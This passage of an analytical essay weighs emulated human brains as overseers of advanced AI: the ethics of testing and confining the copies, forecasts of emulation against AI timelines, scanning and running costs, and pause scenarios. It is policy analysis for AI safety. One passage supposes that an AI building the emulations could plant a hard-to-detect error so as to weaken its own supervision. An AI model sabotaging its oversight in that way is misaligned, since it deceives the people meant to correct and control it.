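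A trusted volunteer's copy would be in a better position than Emma. It would be based on one coherent person, so it would not have to spend millions of years in confused states before it could think clearly. It would also remember agreeing to the project. The table applies some of Bradley and Saad's categories to such an overseer, with an assessment of how far that agreement would help.

| Safeguard | Possible wrong | Would the volunteer's agreement help? |
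|---|---|---|
| Restarting the copy from its scan | Destroying the person it has become | Only if the copy still agrees at the time |
| Disguising tests as real work | Deception | Partly, as when staff agree to unannounced drills |
| Recording its brain activity | Surveillance | Mostly, if outsiders enforce the limits |
| Keeping it off the internet | Confinement | Only if it can leave the job |
| Forbidding upgrades | Stunting | Partly |
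| Removing unwelcome opinions | Brainwashing | No, because the editing could also produce the agreement |
| Denying it a vote | Loss of political rights | No, because it would still live under laws it could not influence |

Bradley and Saad doubt that anyone can give informed consent to being thoroughly deceived. They also argue that the standard for consent should be higher when the harm mainly benefits other people, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. And an emulated person might change so much that an earlier agreement no longer reflected what they wanted.

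The operators might try to compensate for the harm by giving the copy a very pleasant life. Bradley and Saad reply, using an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that having supported a colleague's pay rise does not entitle anyone to punch her in the nose. A pleasant life for one copy also does not compensate another that the operators have deleted. Another proposal is to design workers who want to serve, but with a copied volunteer this would mean rewriting the values for which people chose the volunteer.

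Some people doubt that a computer program could be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give Emma at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's below 1%. Even a 1% chance would be significant at the scale testing requires. Suppose testers ran and deleted a thousand copies, and deleting a copy with such interests were as bad as killing a person. The expected harm would then equal ten deaths. Bradley and Saad argue that anyone imposing this risk must justify it, though they do not claim that such calculations should settle the matter.

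Supporters of emulated oversight could reply that the alternative might be a catastrophe for everyone. Bradley and Saad are wary of this defence because people have often justified atrocities against outsiders as necessary for the greater good. They add that if every developer cuts corners because it expects its rivals to, the expectation is self-fulfilling. The defence is still stronger for a few volunteers guarding against disaster than for a company that sells millions of Emmas. But it works only if the volunteers' copies would reduce the danger substantially, and the case for that depends on premises nobody has been able to test.

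Treating the copies well would also make them more trustworthy in one respect, since overseers have less reason to deceive the people in charge if they are paid, have company and can resign. A right to resign would make it harder for the owner of the hardware to force a copy to approve something. But a copy with full human rights could refuse to be tested in secret, or to be restored to an earlier state after its values had drifted.

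## Timing, cost and side effects

Emulated overseers could help with advanced AI only if they existed in time and somebody could afford to run them. Research towards them might also do harm by giving AI developers new ideas.

### Forecasts for emulation and for AI

Schons expects the first accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. This assumes about $100 million of concentrated funding and software that makes human proofreading of connectomes almost unnecessary. The dates for mice and people assume that emulating a small brain succeeds first. Schons calls them optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher.

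These dates are also for a generic brain. Researchers will have to combine data from many individuals, so Schons expects that the first emulations won't preserve anyone's personality, and gives no date for a copy of a particular person. Other estimates are no earlier. Saad (2025) writes that detailed emulations of the human brain may not be feasible for decades, and *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives 2064 as Anders Sandberg's median date for the technology.

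Some AI forecasts are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also forecast when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The table compares their dates with Schons's.

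| Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish | About 2029 to 2034 | Schons |
| Emulation of a mouse | 2030s, possibly ten years later | Schons |
| Emulation of a generic human brain | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later | Schons |
| AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

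If the AI Futures Project is right, human emulation will come at least 20 years too late to help with the arrival of advanced AI. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* likewise finds "essentially no overlap" between the two sets of dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that many people doubt advanced AI will arrive so soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Even 2030 is more than 15 years before Schons's optimistic date for emulating a human brain. If advanced AI took until the late 2040s, the dates would overlap, but this would help the case for emulated overseers less than it might seem, because a generic brain has no record of good judgment.

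The early dates rely heavily on one piece of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI at the company Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

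The AI Futures Project's views have also changed quickly, and could change back. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario for 2025 to 2027. In August, the group's most bullish forecaster still gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

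METR's measurements of public models are easier to inspect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR tracks a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months (an eightfold increase in a year), and the November update showed that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

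Much of the progress has come in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models do worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Emulating a brain involves both kinds of work. People can check the tracing of a neuron through a stack of images, but choosing which of a synapse's molecules to measure requires judgment, and a wrong choice might not show up for years.

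### Building emulations with the help of AI

If AI reaches human level first, it might then speed up the neuroscience. The memo's author divides the remaining work into three stages:

- Working out how neurons compute and change would take 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments.
- Scanning at least one mouse, emulating it and checking its behaviour would take 2 to 4 months.
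- Scanning a person and reconstructing the brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

Each stage depends on the one before, so the memo's stage estimates add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo gives a very optimistic total of about six months, slightly below that range, and says the work could easily take more than a year.

The most important assumption is that a few months of tests on mice would be enough. The effects of wrong learning rules might take a year to appear, and a faster computer would not shorten the test much, because the living mouse used for comparison still ages at the normal speed. If the first test failed, the researchers would have to start another. The memo acknowledges that a careful team might also want to test monkeys before killing a human volunteer.

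Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process this much. The work has dozens of steps that depend on one another, chemistry limits how fast many of them can go, and some of the skills take researchers years in a laboratory to learn. Schons agrees with the memo's author about the physical limits, but the author assumes an AI that can remove nearly all the other limits.

Even on the memo's faster schedule, people would have to manage human-level AI for about a year without emulated overseers. They would also rely on that AI to build the overseers honestly. An AI that preferred lenient supervision could introduce a small error into the learning rules, and existing tests would probably miss it. So people would need another way to trust the AI before they could trust an emulation it had built.

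### The cost of a scan

The memo's cost estimates deserve some caution. Its author used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively and says the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, are rough and mostly written by Claude. The arithmetic is mostly sound, but several inputs are guesses.

According to the memo, imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopy would take 20 microscopes about four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 192,000 microscope-years. The memo's cost estimate is roughly $100 billion.

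Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper because it needs only light microscopes. The best current version covers about 1.3 cubic millimetres per microscope per year. At that rate, scanning a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Another type of microscope collects images 56 times faster, which would reduce the total to 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes for a one-year scan would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

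This estimate depends most on the factor of 56. The faster microscopes are not yet sharp enough to trace synapses, and the memo assumes that engineers can combine their speed with the resolution of the slower ones. Without that improvement, the equipment for a one-year scan by expansion microscopy would cost more than the memo estimates for electron microscopy.

The cost also depends on how many kinds of molecule must be recorded. One imaging pass can show four to six kinds, and repeated staining can show up to 20. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds. At five kinds per pass, recording 200 would take 40 passes and raise the cost of a $4 billion scan to about $160 billion, if the tissue could survive that much handling.

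Schons's cost estimates for humans also assume that prices will fall. At current prices for microscopes and storage, and with automated proofreading, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, more than the tens of billions budgeted for the entire first human emulation.

### The cost of running an emulated person

The memo estimates that one emulated person would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year if it ran continuously.

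Memory determines the number of chips. The state of 170 trillion synapses has to stay in memory even while most are idle, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes. The memo's main text puts the total at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips. According to the appendix, the central figure of 20,000 chips assumes that engineers first delete many of the weakest synapses, which reduces the total to about 2 petabytes.

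Nobody has shown that a realistic brain simulation would still work properly with these connections deleted. In Asis's model of the fly brain, dropping weak connections changed how well an old memory survived new learning, which is some reason for doubt. Without the deletions, the simulation would need about 40,000 chips and cost about $80,000 an hour, by the memo's estimate.

The most important assumption is therefore the number of bytes needed to model each synapse. Every extra 10 bytes per synapse would add 1.7 petabytes, or about 21,000 chips. A model that tracked enough chemistry to learn as a person does might need many more bytes than the memo allows.

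Speed is limited separately, because the simulation advances in steps of 100 simulated microseconds and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At N times human speed, each step has to finish within 100/N microseconds. Updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds, so ten times human speed is impossible with this number of chips. At five times human speed, each step has 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and communication between chips.

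Five times human speed may be slightly too high. According to the memo's appendix, the calculations at human speed need the full power of about 5,000 chips, so five times that speed would need about 25,000, more than the 20,000 in the central estimate. These limits assume today's general-purpose chips. Specialised hardware might do better, as an experimental Intel chip did for a model of the worm, but that model fitted on a single chip and so avoided the delays of coordinating thousands of them.

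The limit on speed weakens the case for emulated people more than the price does. At five times human speed, Salamon's developer with a four-year lead would get 20 years of thinking time rather than 4,000. That is still useful, but the developer could get much of the benefit by hiring more people, at least for work that people can do in parallel.

Hiring a person would also be far cheaper than running an emulation. An hour of an emulated person's thinking would cost $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed, or 200 and 40 times the $200 an hour that the memo assumes for a senior professional. For an emulation running at human speed to match the professional's rate, the price of computing would have to halve between seven and eight times. That would make AI cheaper too. The memo estimates that 20,000 H100s could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

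This rules out emulated people as mass supervisors of AI. The memo projects that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, and 1% of them could run only 20 emulated people. A government that feared a catastrophe could still pay about $1.75 billion a year to run a board of five. But it would need a reason to prefer them to five living experts, because living experts could start immediately and people must die before they can be emulated.

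### If developers pause AI

A long pause in AI development would give researchers more time to develop emulation. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they do not think companies are on track to align AI that can replace the companies' own researchers. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

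How long a pause emulation would need depends on when the pause begins. If AI had already reached human level and the agreement let scientists use it for neuroscience, the memo's estimate of a year or more might apply. If the pause began earlier, researchers would have to do most of the work themselves, and Schons's optimistic date for emulating even a generic human brain is more than 20 years away.

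The memo's author thinks emulation could matter during the arrival of advanced AI only if there is a pause, and estimates how much early funding would help. Suppose a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and early funding saves Δ months. The benefit is the chance that the pause lasts just long enough for the emulations with the funding but not without it:

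V = e^(−hT) · (1 − e^(−hΔ))

The memo sets T at 12 months and estimates that $100 million would save about 0.3 months, or nine days, and a billion dollars only about two weeks. For $100 million, V is only 0.9% even at the most favourable value of h, one in twelve. Since h is unlikely to be exactly right, the memo uses 0.3% for V. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulated people are useful in principle, a 10% chance that world politics permits a pause, and a ten-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if both hold and the emulations arrive in time. Multiplying these gives a reduction in that risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

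The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the nine-day figure. That figure comes from a guess that everyone's early work on emulation combined would save between half a month and three months, because a capable AI would quickly redo most of it. If early work instead shortened the project from 18 months to 12, the formula would give a benefit of about 14%.

Early funding could reasonably be worth more than this. The calculation assumes that capable AI will be available to build the emulations, which would be false if developers paused before creating it. If people had to do the work themselves in 20 years, and early funding shortened that by a year, the benefit could reach 1.8%, twice the memo's best case. This would require a pause that was likely to last about 20 years.

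Some preparation also takes years, however much money is available. The memo argues that the field could not absorb a billion dollars quickly, because it would have to train people and build laboratories. This is a good reason to expect little from a sudden grant, but also to start before a pause begins. In the comments under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one reader similarly argues that connectomics methods have to improve now if researchers are to have even a basic human connectome by 2040 or 2050.

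The calculation also leaves out the value of finding out whether emulation works. Schons's $100 million programme on small brains would show which measurements an accurate model needs. Governments could stop counting on emulated overseers if the programme failed despite good data, while success would make researchers less likely to kill a volunteer for a scan that missed something essential. The memo's objection is that early data may leave out the molecules that matter. This is a strong argument against mapping a whole mouse brain now, but a weaker one against fly experiments designed to identify those molecules.

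The memo itself is less negative about small grants. It estimates that spending $10 million would do about five times as much good per dollar as spending $100 million, and might be worthwhile.

### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Research that helps emulation might help AI developers more. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes this argument, which has five premises:

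1. Researchers will be able to emulate parts of a brain long before they can emulate a whole person.
2. Some of these partial emulations will have useful abilities that AI systems lack.
3. AI developers will obtain the partial emulations, or the methods behind them, and build on them.
4. Faster progress in AI makes human extinction more likely.
5. The chance of completing a human emulation in time is too small to justify that risk.

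If all five are true, research does harm until it has almost succeeded. According to the essay, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be bad.

Worm and fly models support the first premise. Fly models reproduce feeding and grooming but cannot stand up without help, and nothing suggests that attempts to emulate larger brains will go straight from failure to a complete copy.

The second premise is more doubtful. The essay's author defends it by pointing out that many supporters of emulation expect an emulated person to outthink AI. That would require an ability that AI lacks, and researchers will have put at least part of that ability into a computer before the emulation is complete. Somebody could then, for example, take a model of a mouse's brain, enlarge its cortex and train it.

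This is a strong objection to emulating people in order to outthink AI. It is weaker against emulated overseers, who are supposed to be valuable for their honesty and judgment. An overseer could be useful without outperforming AI at anything developers would want to copy. But it would have to keep learning for months, and the rules that let a human brain learn from so little experience might well interest AI developers.

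The danger also depends on the kind of research. One commenter argues that a connectome mainly shows what an animal has learned, not how it learns, and that thousands of smaller studies have already described the cortex in detail. The commenter would use connectomes to study the brain regions behind innate drives such as compassion, which might help with alignment. These regions contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and researchers characterise about ten a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years at that rate. The essay's author agrees "a little bit" that connectomics might do more good than harm. Mapping is therefore probably safer than working out the brain's learning rules, but an emulated overseer would need both.

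Secrecy might prevent AI developers from using the results, but the essay's author doubts that a project large enough to emulate a person could keep its methods from leaking. That seems right, since the work needs thousands of microscopes and the people to run them. The fourth premise is a view about AI in general. Someone who expects advanced AI to go well would reject it, but would also have less reason to want emulated overseers.

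The fifth premise depends on how long a copy has to stay accurate to be useful. One commenter guessed that large teams of copies might do important work if each stayed accurate for ten hours, and that a month would probably be enough. Copies that lasted 30 seconds would add little to existing AI. A month of accurate behaviour requires good learning rules, so most of the benefit would come late in the research, as the essay claims. At $40,000 per copy per hour, a month of work by 100 copies would cost about $2.9 billion.

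The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. Neuroscience contributed to early ideas such as artificial neural networks, but very little to recent progress. The memo estimates that neuroscience now accounts for 3% of AI progress on average, with zero as the most likely value, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying 3% by 7% by 365 days gives 0.8 days.

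The calculation's most important assumption is that emulation research is average neuroscience. The essay's claim is about research that succeeds in extracting how the brain learns, which could be far more useful to AI developers than the average study. The amount of spending in the calculation is also small compared with the cost of emulating a person. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring advanced AI forward by about 11 weeks.

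AI progress in 2026 is good evidence that developers do not need help from neuroscience. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with no sign of a bottleneck. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues extrapolate trends such as automation and researchers' productivity, and do not include neuroscience. If they are right about 2027, the first accurate emulation of a fly will come too late to affect the result.

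Progress could still slow down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will later limit AI research. Ideas from the brain would then be more valuable. The memo accounts for this by assuming a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, but this raises the estimated speed-up from spending $100 million to only about two and a half days.

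The worry is most serious during a pause in AI research, which is also when emulation would have the most time to succeed. If an agreement banned ordinary AI research but allowed brain emulation, emulation laboratories could become one of the main sources of new ideas for AI. The essay predicts that this would erode the pause, because emulation research would in effect be AGI research. A pause agreement would therefore have to cover emulation too, perhaps by allowing brain mapping and work on small animals while restricting research on how the human cortex learns.
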